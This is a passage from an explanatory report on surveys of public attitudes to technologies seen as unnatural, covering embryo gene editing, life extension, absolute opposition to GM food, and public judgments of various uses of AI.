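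Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier researchers had asked about selecting for high IQ. This difference in wording may explain much of the unusually high support for non-medical testing. The scenarios also made predictions of IQ look as reliable as predictions of heart disease, when they are less reliable.

*Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reports that four in five of the 1,100 people surveyed had at least some concerns about how embryo screening could be used. Its publisher, the think tank EPPC, wants legal limits on the technology. The finding is compatible with the more favourable surveys, because someone can support screening for heart disease and still worry about how others will use it.

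### "Meddling with nature"

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he said he had edited to make them less susceptible to HIV. Scientists and the public condemned him at once, and ABC News asked in a headline whether the work was scientific advancement or playing God. Such editing is called heritable, or germline, because the children can pass the changes on to their own children. Making gene-edited babies is still illegal, but a New York startup, Origin Genomics, hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

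In 2021, Pew Research Center asked survey respondents to choose between two statements about editing embryos to prevent disease. Fifty-two per cent chose the statement that it is "meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross", and 46 per cent chose the statement that humans are always trying to better themselves and this is no different. Pew found a similarly close split in 2016.

The 52 per cent figure does not measure how many Americans oppose embryo editing because it is unnatural. Only 30 per cent called its widespread use a bad idea for society, so at least 22 per cent of adults thought that editing embryos meddled with nature but did not call it a bad idea. The first statement also combines two claims, so somebody who thinks that editing crosses a line because a baby can't consent can choose it only by agreeing that editing meddles with nature as well.

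Many people do have such reasons. In the same survey, 53 per cent said gene editing would be more acceptable if used only in adults who could consent, and 48 per cent said the same if the effects did not pass to future generations. Fifty-five per cent expected gene editing to widen the gap between people with higher and lower incomes. Eighty-four per cent thought that even if some people used it appropriately, others would use it in morally unacceptable ways.

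Religious commitment divides people far more here than it does on human cloning. Among highly religious respondents, 72 per cent chose the statement about meddling, while 64 per cent of the least religious chose the alternative. However, some participants in the focus groups that accompanied Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016) rejected the meddling view on religious grounds, arguing that God intended humans to make the most of their abilities.

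A more recent survey separates several of these objections. Renner, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on human gene editing*, questioned 2,517 US adults in October 2025. The following shares at least somewhat agreed:

- 70 per cent that gene editing will have harmful unintended consequences
- 60 per cent that it will cross boundaries that nobody should ever cross
- 48 per cent that it will make it too difficult to say what is human
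- 48 per cent that humanity should not have the power to edit the germline
- 45 per cent that editing the germline is wrong whatever the potential benefits

The fourth statement comes closest to the playing-God heuristic, because it is about who should have a power rather than what will happen. Considerably fewer people agreed with it than with the prediction of harm. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the first three statements were about human gene editing in general and the last two only about heritable changes. Still, worry about consequences seems at least as common as the feeling that humans are exceeding their authority.

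In the same survey, 60.5 per cent of respondents thought gene editing would be at least somewhat beneficial to society, and 59.7 per cent thought it would cross boundaries. At least a fifth must therefore have believed both.

### Treating disease and improving traits

Americans distinguish sharply between gene editing as therapy and as enhancement, which means improving a trait in someone who is already healthy. In Pew Research Center's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (2018), 72 per cent said it would be appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. Only 19 per cent said the same about making a baby more intelligent, and 80 per cent said that would take medical technology too far.

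The gap looks even larger in the 2021 survey, where 71 per cent favoured gene editing to treat a disease a person already has and only 5 per cent favoured using it to make a baby more attractive. But these uses differ in more than purpose, because patients may be able to consent and babies can't. The 2018 comparison is fairer because both questions concerned babies.

The 2018 results fit better with the sense of "natural" that means normal for the species than with an objection to human interference. Curing a disease and raising intelligence both involve changing a baby's genes, so people who objected mainly to interference should have judged them about equally. But curing a disease, like removing a sixth finger, brings a child closer to what is normal for humans, while raising intelligence may take a child beyond the usual range.

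Pew's 2016 survey of 4,726 adults supports this interpretation. Pew described synthetic blood that would increase a healthy person's speed, strength and stamina, and varied the size of the improvement but not how artificial the blood was. Forty-seven per cent thought it an appropriate use of technology if the result equalled the person's own peak abilities, but only 28 per cent did if it took the person far above any human known to date.

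Other explanations for the gap may be better. A sick baby needs help more than a healthy one, so therapy offers a greater benefit for the same risk. Enhancement could also be unfair. In the 2016 survey, 73 per cent thought brain chips to improve concentration would increase inequality because only wealthy people could get them at first. A few people enhanced to be very strong could also dominate a sport, whereas someone whom treatment returns to peak form threatens other competitors much less.

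In 2016, 34 per cent of Americans said that elective cosmetic surgery takes technology too far, while in 2021, 74 per cent opposed editing a baby to be more attractive. This suggests that improving looks isn't people's main objection to such embryo editing. Cosmetic surgery is familiar, affects only the patient and is usually the patient's own choice, but the survey questions were too different to show which of these differences matters most.

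### Living to 120

Treatments that slow ageing raise different worries, because their main effects would fall on society as a whole. In 2013, Pew asked 2,012 Americans about treatments that would allow the average person to live to at least 120. Fifty-one per cent said this would be bad for society and 41 per cent said it would be good. Fifty-six per cent said they would not want the treatments themselves and 38 per cent said they would, but 68 per cent thought most other people would want them.

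Fifty-eight per cent agreed that such treatments would be "fundamentally unnatural". Even more people, two-thirds in each case, agreed with three practical objections: that only the wealthy would have access, that longer lives would strain natural resources, and that scientists would offer the treatments before they fully understood the health effects. Pew Research Center had developed its more specific questions after pilot interviews in which people said in their own words what the idea brought to mind, so the worries about overpopulation and inequality did not come only from the pollsters.

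Agreement with an objection doesn't show how much it matters to a person's overall judgment. The best predictor of whether people thought life extension would be good or bad for society was whether they thought a longer working life would make the economy more productive. Seventy per cent of those who considered life extension good expected this gain, compared with a quarter of those who considered it bad. Roughly 65 per cent of people who expected an economic gain thought life extension would be good, compared with a little over a fifth of those who didn't expect one.

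Beliefs about nature were also associated with views of life extension. Earlier in the interview, 32 per cent had said that medical advances that prolong life are bad because they interfere with the natural cycle of life. Only 25 per cent of this group thought that life extension would be good for society, compared with 52 per cent of those who considered such advances generally good. The difference is large, but smaller than the one for the economy. Either association could arise because people who like the idea of longer lives expect them to have good effects and see little wrong with them, as the affect heuristic would predict.

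Religion had almost no effect on views of life extension. Of the people who believed in God or a universal spirit, 42 per cent thought it would be good for society, compared with 40 per cent of those who did not believe.

Worries about ill health are the hardest for the survey to separate from objections to unnaturalness. The question mentioned slower ageing but did not promise that people would stay healthy until 120. Some respondents may have imagined an extra thirty years in a nursing home, which is a good reason to refuse the treatment whether or not it is natural. When Pew asked how long they would like to live, the median answer was 90. That may reflect a sense of the proper length of a human life, or what people have seen happen to relatives in their nineties. Pollsters could distinguish these explanations by telling half their respondents that they would stay healthy and leaving health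 unspecified for the other half.

### Cause or justification

People who object that cloning is unnatural, or that it is playing God, may have judged it wrong for that reason or may have found the reason afterwards, and they would give a pollster the same answer either way. Several of these polls make the two harder to distinguish by attaching a reason to the judgment, as Gallup did in 1978 and Pew did with "meddling with nature" and "the natural cycle of life".

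In the embryo screening survey, seeing a list of concerns reduced participants' approval, which shows that reasons can affect a judgment as well as justify it. Because participants saw the whole list, the survey doesn't show whether unnaturalness itself had this effect. Testing that would require an experiment that changes how natural a treatment seems while holding its risks and benefits constant. Waytz and Young's comparison of new and established procedures came close, but it varied novelty rather than naturalness.

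Researchers could also get evidence by following the same people for long enough to see their views change. Suppose someone opposes embryo editing today, but in twenty years has a healthy grandchild because of it. If editing gradually comes to seem natural to them and their disapproval fades afterwards, the sense of unnaturalness may well have helped cause the disapproval. If they first decide that editing is fine and only later stop calling it unnatural, they were probably using the word to justify their disapproval.

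## Opposition that ignores benefits

Some opponents of new technologies say that no benefit could change their minds, unlike a grandparent who comes to accept embryo editing because of a healthy grandchild. Psychologists have studied this kind of opposition mainly in attitudes to genetically modified (GM) food, and they disagree about whether people who say this mean it.

### Protected values

A protected value is one that its holder says should not be traded for any amount of benefit. In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca published a set of questions for measuring such values. Other researchers call them sacred values, although they need not be religious. *Omission and Compromise* describes them as values that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out comparisons and trade-offs.

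Opposing a technology whatever its benefits is different from giving a lot of weight to an objection to it. Suppose a modified crop would prevent some deaths from malnutrition. Ana thinks growing it is as bad as 1,000 deaths, so she could accept it if it prevented more than that. Ben thinks nobody should grow it, however many deaths it would prevent.

| Deaths the crop would prevent | Ana | Ben |
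|---|---|---|
| 100 | Opposes | Opposes |
| 900 | Opposes | Opposes |
| 1,100 | Accepts | Opposes |
| 1,000,000 | Accepts | Opposes |

Ana and Ben would both oppose a crop that prevents 900 deaths, so a poll that asked only about that crop could not distinguish them. Ana subtracts 1,000 from the number of deaths prevented and accepts the crop if the result is positive. To describe Ben with the same formula, we would have to replace 1,000 with infinity, so no number of deaths prevented would be enough. They also differ on whether two such crops are worse than one. Ana would want two crops to prevent more than 2,000 deaths in total, but twice infinity is still infinity, so the formula gives Ben no reason to consider two crops worse than one.

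If Ben literally gave infinite weight to stopping modified crops, he would also have to spend all his time and money on it, since nothing else could matter as much. More plausibly, he follows a rule about what people may do and pursues his other goals within its limits.

### A survey of Americans

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, adapted Baron and Spranca's questions for a survey in the summer of 2013. Their sample matched the US population on age, gender and income. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

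- They did not oppose it.
- It should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
- Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- It would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise.

The researchers called participants absolutists if they opposed genetic engineering and agreed with the second statement. After removing people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves, they had 803 participants. Of these, 515 (64 per cent) opposed genetic engineering, and 366 (71 per cent of opponents and 46 per cent of the whole sample) were absolutists.

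Participants also read four descriptions of someone eating GM food, such as tomatoes with added genes to keep them fresh, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Absolutists also scored higher on a general questionnaire about disgust. This suggests that people who are easily disgusted may be more likely to become absolutists, though a survey can't establish that.

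For comparison, Scott and colleagues asked the same four questions about fishing in a way that kills dolphins. Anger distinguished the absolutists from other opponents of this fishing, whereas disgust did so for GM food. But 72 per cent of participants said that such fishing should be prohibited whatever the benefits. It is hard to believe that so many people would let a village starve to save a few dolphins, so some were probably expressing strong disapproval rather than a rule without exceptions. Some opponents of GM food may have done the same.

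In an analysis of support for legal restrictions on GM food, disgust was also a much weaker predictor than perceived risk, with standardised coefficients of 0.12 and 0.55. In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) argue that perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' judgments as disgust did, and that the survey contains no evidence of real absolutism. The original authors rejected this critique in a published reply.

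The comparison can somewhat understate the influence of disgust because controlling for risk can hide part of it, as with tampering in the geothermal survey. When Scott and colleagues allowed for disgust making the food seem riskier, they estimated that disgust had a total effect of 0.34. The importance of risk also doesn't settle whether absolutists exist, since Ben could think that modified crops are dangerous and still want to ban them even if they were safe.

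### Fear or disgust

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, suspected that Scott and colleagues' survey had measured the wrong emotion. People often call anything they dislike "disgusting", and the survey had not asked about fear. It had also measured disgust and attitudes to GM food in the same 15-minute session, so participants might have guessed the hypothesis.

Royzman and colleagues therefore spread their study of 130 University of Pennsylvania students over six weeks. The students rated how disgusting they found seven unpleasant events, such as stepping on dog poop or touching someone's bloody cut. In a separate session three weeks earlier or later, they rated the same events for more specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second session, they answered a supposedly unrelated survey about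 politics and technology.

Students who found the events more disgusting were more opposed to GM food (a correlation of 0.25), which replicates the original finding. But the combined score for nausea, gagging and loss of appetite barely correlated with opposition (0.03), while feeling creeped out correlated at 0.25. Royzman and colleagues concluded that the important trait was sensitivity to vague or uncertain threats. General ratings of disgust also predicted opposition to nuclear power and stem cell research, neither of which involves eating.

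The case for fear depends heavily on the phrase "creeped out". When the researchers asked 42 of the students what they usually felt when something creeped them out, 35 chose "nervous/uneasy" and seven chose "sickened/grossed out". But the study's second measure of fear, wanting to run away, had a correlation of only 0.001 with opposition to GM food. If a general tendency to feel threatened explained the opposition, that measure should have predicted opposition too.

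Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, replied that disgust protects people from disease in general, not only from eating contaminated food. Only one of the seven events, finding mould on leftovers, involved food, so gagging was a poor measure of disgust at the others. They also reported a study in which 1,559 Americans, Germans and French people imagined someone eating a GM apple or GM salmon, then chose the face that best matched their own reaction. For the apple, 23 per cent chose a disgusted face and 19 per cent a frightened one; for the salmon, 31 and 20 per cent did. The rest, about half or more in each case, chose an angry or neutral face.

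How many people report disgust at genetically engineered food depends heavily on the options they are given. In Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues' *Measurement is the core disgust problem* (2018), 922 people said how they felt about genetically engineering plants and animals for food. One group could choose only between anger and disgust, and 62 per cent chose disgust. Another group had 12 options, and 3 per cent chose "grossed out". A third group described their thoughts in their own words, and fewer than 2 per cent used a word related to disgust.

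The list of 12 options may have made disgust look rarer than it is, because it included several words for unease, such as "worried", "suspicious" and "afraid", but only one for disgust. The open question was not about feelings, and only 14 per cent of people mentioned any. Still, among absolutists given the 12 options, 27 per cent chose "suspicious" and 22 per cent "worried", compared with 7 per cent for "grossed out". If disgust were the main source of absolute opposition, more should have chosen "grossed out".

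### Whether absolutists mean what they say

Fear and disgust are both compatible with a fixed prohibition, so the dispute over them does not settle whether people have one. Royzman and colleagues doubted that they do. They thought people who agree with these statements are expressing strong opinions about danger, and might revise them if given a good counterexample.

Their own survey can't test this, because they asked whether there should be "restrictions" on GM food whatever its benefits and risks, whereas Scott and colleagues asked about prohibition. Someone who happily eats GM food could still want safety checks on it under all circumstances.

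Five later studies in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* examined the statement about prohibition. Most of the apparent absolutists either misunderstood it or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer validly, the share of absolutists fell almost to zero. With help imagining a world where GM food was safe and useful, most opponents were also willing to welcome it.

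The screening may have made absolutism look rarer than it is. Some people may oppose GM food so strongly that they cannot imagine it being safe, and excluding them would remove some of the people most likely to be absolutists. But the result about the imagined world is hard to reconcile with a fixed prohibition, since Ben would oppose the crop in that world too.

A German survey gives another reason to doubt the standard questions. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, asked 636 people about genetically engineered crops, and 76 per cent opposed them. Opponents agreed with an average of 2.29 out of three absolutist statements. Even moderate opponents agreed with an average of 1.97, which is odd if the statements measure support for an unconditional ban.

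Supporters of genetic engineering responded to three reversed statements, such as that it should be allowed no matter how great the risks and how small the benefits. On average, they agreed with 1.42 of them. Hardly anyone can believe that farmers should be free to grow a crop that poisons people and has no benefits, so at least some participants must have used the statements to show which side they were on.

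Opponents were also somewhat less willing to accept harm for a greater good in a case unrelated to GM crops. When asked about a runaway train, 67 per cent of opponents and 79 per cent of supporters said they would divert it so that it killed one person instead of five. Most opponents therefore accepted a trade-off involving human lives, but they might still reject one involving GM crops, because a person can hold a protected value about a single subject.

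### Trades, arguments and knowledge

Baron and Leshner found in 2000 that people will set aside protected values when they have a strong enough reason. Scott and colleagues point out that many American opponents of GM food probably eat it regularly, since packaged foods often contain modified corn and soybeans. This is only weak evidence that these opponents would set aside their values, because they may not know they are eating GM food. The golden rice experiment described earlier involved a real choice, but it measured aversion to playing God rather than absolute opposition.

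People can also refuse a trade for political reasons. Nawaz and Satterfield (2022), in *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, offered 1,478 people in the US and Canada trades such as more gene editing in return for less pesticide, and let them decline to choose. People critical of industrial agriculture were the most likely to express absolute opposition. Some of them may have thought farmers could use less pesticide without gene editing, which is a reason to reject the trade even for someone willing to weigh harms and benefits.

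In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues tested whether information about benefits reduces absolute opposition. They showed participants ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness and help to end world hunger. Of those who answered the absolutism questions before seeing the arguments, 35 per cent were absolutists, compared with 29 per cent of those who answered afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study had only 337 usable responses. If the two groups were about the same size, the results are consistent with anything from a slight increase to a drop of about 16 points, or almost half of the absolutists.

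The kind of argument may matter more than the number of arguments. In a 2019 conference presentation, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported that between 9 and 31 per cent of people changed their attitude after reading an argument about playing God, naturalness, safety or morality, depending on the argument. Most people kept their attitude whichever argument they read, but people seldom abandon a strong opinion, absolute or not, after reading one argument.

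Better knowledge might reduce opposition, since many opponents know little about the subject. Jauernig and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fernbach and others in which the most extreme opponents thought they knew more about GM food than other people did, but scored worse on a test of genetics. This doesn't show that teaching them genetics would change their minds, because people who already dislike GM food may avoid learning about it. Royzman and colleagues suggest explaining how genetic engineering works, so that it seems less mysterious.

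An industry study offers some support for this approach. Fast Casual's *Transparency* (2025) reports that shoppers became more willing to buy gene-edited pork, eggs, tomatoes and bananas after learning how and why producers had edited them. Because shoppers learned both together, either the explanation of the process or the reason for using it could have been responsible. An average increase could also come entirely from people who had no firm objection beforehand.

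Some people oppose gene editing on principle even when it would improve animal welfare. *Is gene editing an acceptable alternative to castration in pigs?* describes people's reactions to editing pigs to prevent the unpleasant taste in their meat that farmers now prevent by castration. Objections to any genetic modification, usually moral ones, accounted for 38 per cent of the opposition. Other opponents worried about unknown consequences, a concern that evidence could in principle address.

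### How many people hold a fixed prohibition

The standard question still produces high figures. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States*, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 1,599 people in three countries. Most opponents in each country said they would prohibit genetically engineered food whatever its risks and benefits. The table combines this result with the earlier ones. Its figures for the shares of everyone surveyed in the three-country research come from the 2019 presentation.

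| Sample | Oppose it | Opponents who would prohibit it regardless | Everyone who would prohibit it regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Scott and colleagues | 64% | 71% | 46% |
| Online sample, Cusimano and colleagues | 46% | 74% | 34% |
| US, Inbar and colleagues | 65% | 81% | 53% |
| Germany, Inbar and colleagues | 83% | 87% | 73% |
| France, Inbar and colleagues | 91% | 93% | 85% |

These figures are best read as upper limits on the number of people who would want a ban whatever the risks and benefits. In the study by Cusimano and colleagues, 60 per cent of the absolutists who described their thoughts in their own words mentioned only harm and risk. Some of them might still want a ban if those risks disappeared, but most opponents in the later studies accepted GM food when they imagined it as safe and useful.

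Inbar and colleagues found that professed absolutists considered the issue more important than other opponents did, were less willing to eat genetically engineered food and were more willing to campaign against it. But strong opposition could produce these differences even if it were conditional.

Probably few people would oppose GM food regardless of its benefits, though the screening may have made the estimate of nearly zero too low. In the US, a third to half of people say their opposition is absolute, but most of them probably have a strong aversion that could change. Another 12 to 19 per cent oppose GM food without making that claim.

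An aversion that could change in principle may still be very stable in practice. Someone who would accept GM food if it were safe, but distrusts every scientist and company that says it is, will vote for a ban as reliably as Ben.

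## Artificial intelligence judged as unnatural

Unlike a GM tomato, artificial intelligence has no natural version to compare it with. Americans still call some uses of AI unnatural, and they find those uses less acceptable than others. It is unclear whether they have the same idea of naturalness as someone who prefers natural vitamins.

### One hundred things to do with AI

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. They surveyed 589 people who matched the US population on sex, age and political affiliation, using 100 short descriptions of things people might do. Forty were personal uses of AI, such as asking it for relationship advice, and forty were uses by organisations, such as letting it grade students. The other twenty were ways of treating AI systems, such as thanking an assistant or deleting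 a companion that asks not to be "killed".

Each participant judged 12 of these, chosen at random. For each one, they ticked any of five qualities they thought applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

The researchers tested whether the share of people who ticked each quality could predict the average acceptability rating. They fitted a model to 99 of the descriptions, used it to predict the hundredth, and repeated this for every description. The five qualities predicted 91.4 per cent of the variance in average acceptability, compared with 69.6 per cent for risk and benefit alone. Unnaturalness, dishonesty and accountability together added about 22 percentage points, but this comparison doesn't show how much came from unnaturalness.

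Each coefficient is the predicted change in acceptability if the share of people ticking that quality rose from zero to 100 per cent and the other shares stayed the same.

| Quality | Personal uses | Uses by organisations | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 | −2.74 |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 | −2.73 |
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 | −2.01 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11 | −0.99 | −0.81 |
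| Creates benefit | 2.72 | 1.05 | 0.26 |

Unnaturalness has the largest negative coefficient in all three groups, though it is only slightly larger than the one for dishonesty in the last group. For example, 97 per cent of participants called a romantic relationship with an AI robot unnatural. That lowers its predicted rating by 1.54 points (0.97 × 1.59) to 1.91, compared with an actual average of 1.89. For letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs, the share was 62 per cent, which lowers the predicted rating by 1.62 points to 1.34, compared with an actual average of 1.31. If nobody had ticked "unnatural" and nothing else had changed, the predicted ratings would be about 3.4 for the romance and 3.0 for the bombs, both still on the unacceptable side of the scale.

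The figure of 91.4 per cent applies to average ratings rather than individual ones. Differences between the descriptions accounted for only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, so even perfect predictions of the averages would leave most of that variation unexplained. The researchers also chose the five qualities, from a list of 12, that had best predicted acceptability in a pilot study, and about two thirds of the descriptions in the main study came from that pilot. This probably makes the model look a little more accurate than it is.

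### Whether the prediction is circular

Someone who hates the idea of a robot lover may tick "unnatural" just to express that dislike. That answer would then predict the acceptability rating without explaining it. Eriksson and colleagues ran several checks for this problem.

Across the 100 descriptions, the negative qualities mostly did not rise and fall together, which suggests that participants weren't ticking boxes only to show dislike. Unnaturalness had little correlation with risk (0.18), dishonesty (0.10) or reduced accountability (−0.01), so participants weren't using it as another word for "dangerous". But its correlation with benefit was −0.62. Participants tended to call a use unnatural when they saw little benefit in it, which makes it hard to separate the two judgments.

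Another check compared people who found a use acceptable with people who found the same use unacceptable. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were more unnatural (a correlation of 0.55) and which were riskier (0.69). They agreed much less about which were more beneficial (0.20).

The strictest check used the researchers' "acceptability-neutral" measures, which keep an unpopular use from scoring high just because it has more critics. Each score is the average of the percentages for people who reject the use and people who accept it. If 80 per cent of those who reject a use call it unnatural, compared with 20 per cent of those who accept it, the score is 50 per cent, however many people are in each group. With these measures, the five qualities predicted 46.6 per cent of the variance, about half the original figure and slightly below the 50 per cent target the researchers had set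 in advance for their main test.

This check is probably too strict. If seeing something as unnatural leads people to reject it, the people who see it that way will be concentrated among the critics, and averaging the groups removes part of that effect. The scores are also noisy, because only about 70 people judged each description and very few of them accepted the least popular ones. The qualities probably explain between 46.6 and 91.4 per cent. Only an experiment could show whether seeing something as unnatural causes people to reject it.

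### What participants may have meant

The table gives a selection of the ratings. The last four columns show the percentage of participants who ticked each quality.

| Use of AI | Acceptability (1 to 7) | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42 | 11 | 26 | 97 |
| An AI version of yourself for others to talk to after your death | 2.42 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 92 |
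| AI decides whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94 | 8 | 38 | 62 |
| A robot cares for an elderly parent | 2.82 | 68 | 43 | 14 | 55 |
| AI replaces a worker because it is more efficient | 3.68 | 35 | 63 | 21 | 40 |
| AI makes a dating profile more attractive | 3.23 | 19 | 48 | 84 | 35 |
| A car drives with no human on board | 3.43 | 94 | 35 | 3 | 28 |
| AI helps to discover drugs | 4.89 | 42 | 57 | 11 | 14 |
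| AI drafts emails and summarises meetings | 5.88 | 15 | 76 | 8 | 8 |

Humans made everything in the table, email software as much as robot lovers. If "unnatural" just means made by humans, the naturalness heuristic can't explain why people judge these uses so differently. It could only make them warier of AI in general.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the pattern well either. Hardly anyone had experience of AI in drug discovery or as a daily assistant for people with cognitive disabilities, yet only 14 per cent called the first use unnatural and 11 per cent the second.

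Participants were most likely to call AI unnatural in activities that normally take place between people, or between people and their own bodies. Besides romance and talking to the dead, these included letting AI decide which friends to keep (80 per cent), having a robot look after children (78 per cent) and having one deliver a baby (75 per cent). This fits the sense of "natural" that means normal for the species, as do the ratings for physically merging with AI. When the purpose of merging was to regain abilities lost through injury or illness, 44 per cent called it unnatural and its average acceptability was 4.36. When the purpose was to enhance cognitive abilities, the figures were 64 per cent and 2.70. Participants also saw more benefit and less risk in the treatment than in the enhancement, a distinction similar to the one Americans make in gene editing.

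Responses about nuclear weapons are harder to interpret because no way of launching them is natural. Some participants may have meant that a human should decide whether millions of people die, while others may have ticked the box because the idea seemed insane.

"Unnatural" can also mean little more than "odd". Nearly half of participants (46 per cent) called it unnatural to apologise to an AI system after giving it confusing instructions, but they rated it highly acceptable, at 5.25. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that unnaturalness captures an intuitive part of moral judgment that rational calculation doesn't fully explain. That is plausible for the robot romance, but the researchers did not ask participants what they felt or meant by the word.

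### AI and playing God

Direct tests of whether people think AI developers are playing God are hard to find. Waytz and Young came closest when they asked about drones in warfare, because they described the drones as aircraft that "operate autonomously to fire missiles on enemy targets". Participants who saw drone warfare as playing God disapproved of it more, but the link was weaker than for vaccines or GM organisms. The description also combined autonomy with killing, so participants may have objected to the killing rather than the autonomy.

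Lombrozo reports in Nautilus that Waytz and Young argue that aversion to playing God could hold back robotics and artificial intelligence. This is a guess based on their results for other technologies, and the accusation fits some uses of AI better than others. Someone who builds a talking copy of a dead relative might seem to be taking a power that humans should not have. But a general who lets software choose targets is giving up control that critics want humans to keep.

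### Jobs, honesty and catastrophe

Many objections to AI are predictions of harm that don't depend on a preference for natural things. For example, a person may expect to lose a job or think that an AI system could start a war. Surveys usually ask about objections of this kind. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures perceived risk with questions about unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes and also analyses acceptance largely in terms of perceived benefits and concerns.

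In the American ratings, these concerns often seem enough to explain people's judgments. Almost everyone thought a car with no human on board was risky, while 28 per cent thought it was unnatural. The main complaint about the improved dating profile was dishonesty. People rated replacing a worker slightly negatively even though 63 per cent saw a benefit in it. The most obvious reason is sympathy for the worker, which none of the five rated qualities covers.

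The digital copy of a dead person is a better candidate for an objection based on unnaturalness. Participants rated it 2.42, even though most did not consider it risky or dishonest and only 3 per cent thought it reduced accountability. But few saw any benefit in it, and some may have worried about grieving relatives without calling that a risk.

An experiment by Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) comes closer to a matched-outcome design. They asked 578 people to rate the moral acceptability of different agents performing a task such as diagnosing cancer. Participants found it less acceptable to use AI than to employ a human, and more acceptable to use AI in a high-status organisation than in a low-status one. The same software is equally artificial in a famous hospital and an obscure one, so naturalness can't explain the difference between organisations. Schenk and colleagues attribute both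 results to social status, though participants may also have expected a better hospital to check the AI's work more carefully.

### Risk and benefit in Germany

A German study seems to leave almost no variation in judgments of AI for unnaturalness to explain. In *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 people about 71 statements, such as "AI raises living standards". Participants rated each prospect's risk, its usefulness, and how positive or negative it was overall. Perceived risk and benefit explained 96.5 per cent of the variance in the average overall ratings, and benefit was the stronger predictor (standardised coefficients of 0.672 for benefit and −0.490 for risk).

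The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they asked about different things. Brauner and colleagues asked whether a development would be positive, while Eriksson and colleagues asked whether an action was acceptable. A useful development is positive almost by definition, and ratings of usefulness and positivity had a correlation of 0.90. Many of the German statements also described abilities or outcomes, such as AI being humorous or criminals misusing it, rather than someone's decision, and it makes little sense to ask whether an outcome is dishonest or reduces accountability.

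Brauner and colleagues also did not ask about unnaturalness, which could have affected the answers about benefit. Given the correlation of −0.62 in the American data, someone who finds an artificial family member unnatural may well call it useless. The German results show that researchers can predict attitudes to AI without asking about naturalness, but they don't rule out that it affects those attitudes.

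In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner and colleagues report that ratings of risk and benefit explained 82 per cent of the differences in overall attitude towards AI among members of the public, but 55 per cent among 119 academic AI experts. The experts' attitudes evidently depended more on other factors, although random error has a larger effect in a small sample. Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did.

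### AI as a moral issue

Some people oppose AI in a way that looks like a protected value. In the working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They first analysed 69,890 US news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that headlines about AI used about as much moral language as those about GM organisms and vaccines. Moral language in the AI headlines rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. But headlines show how journalists write about AI, and a headline about students cheating with a chatbot uses moral language without implying that AI itself is wrong.

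The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications. Opposition ranged from 6 to 44 per cent, depending on the application. Most opponents said their view did not depend on the consequences, the amount of use made no difference, and the application would be wrong everywhere. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth application it covered.

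Similar questions produced high figures for absolute opposition to GM food, and these questions probably have the same weakness. Opponents of AI art might relent if they imagined that artists lost nothing by it, as most opponents of GM food did when they imagined it as safe and useful. Opponents were also a minority for every application, so the people who claim that benefits would not change their minds are an even smaller minority.

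People who moralised one application of AI, such as art, also tended to moralise others, such as legal AI, and a statistical model with a single underlying factor described the answers best. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret this factor as a general moral sentiment, which people then justify in practical terms. A general distrust of AI companies or a belief that all these systems are unreliable could produce the same pattern, so the practical reasons people give may be their real ones.

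A single factor is consistent with the wide range of ratings in the other American survey, from 1.31 for nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an assistant. The factor describes differences between people, while the ratings describe differences between uses. One person can be more hostile than another to every use of AI even if both prefer AI scheduling to AI judges.

The last study tested whether these attitudes predict behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back 75 and 573 days after the surveys for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants with moralisation scores one standard deviation higher used AI 42 per cent less. The long delay makes it unlikely that participants were just trying to be consistent with their earlier answers. But people who doubted that AI could grade well would also have used it less, and they may have had higher moralisation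 scores.

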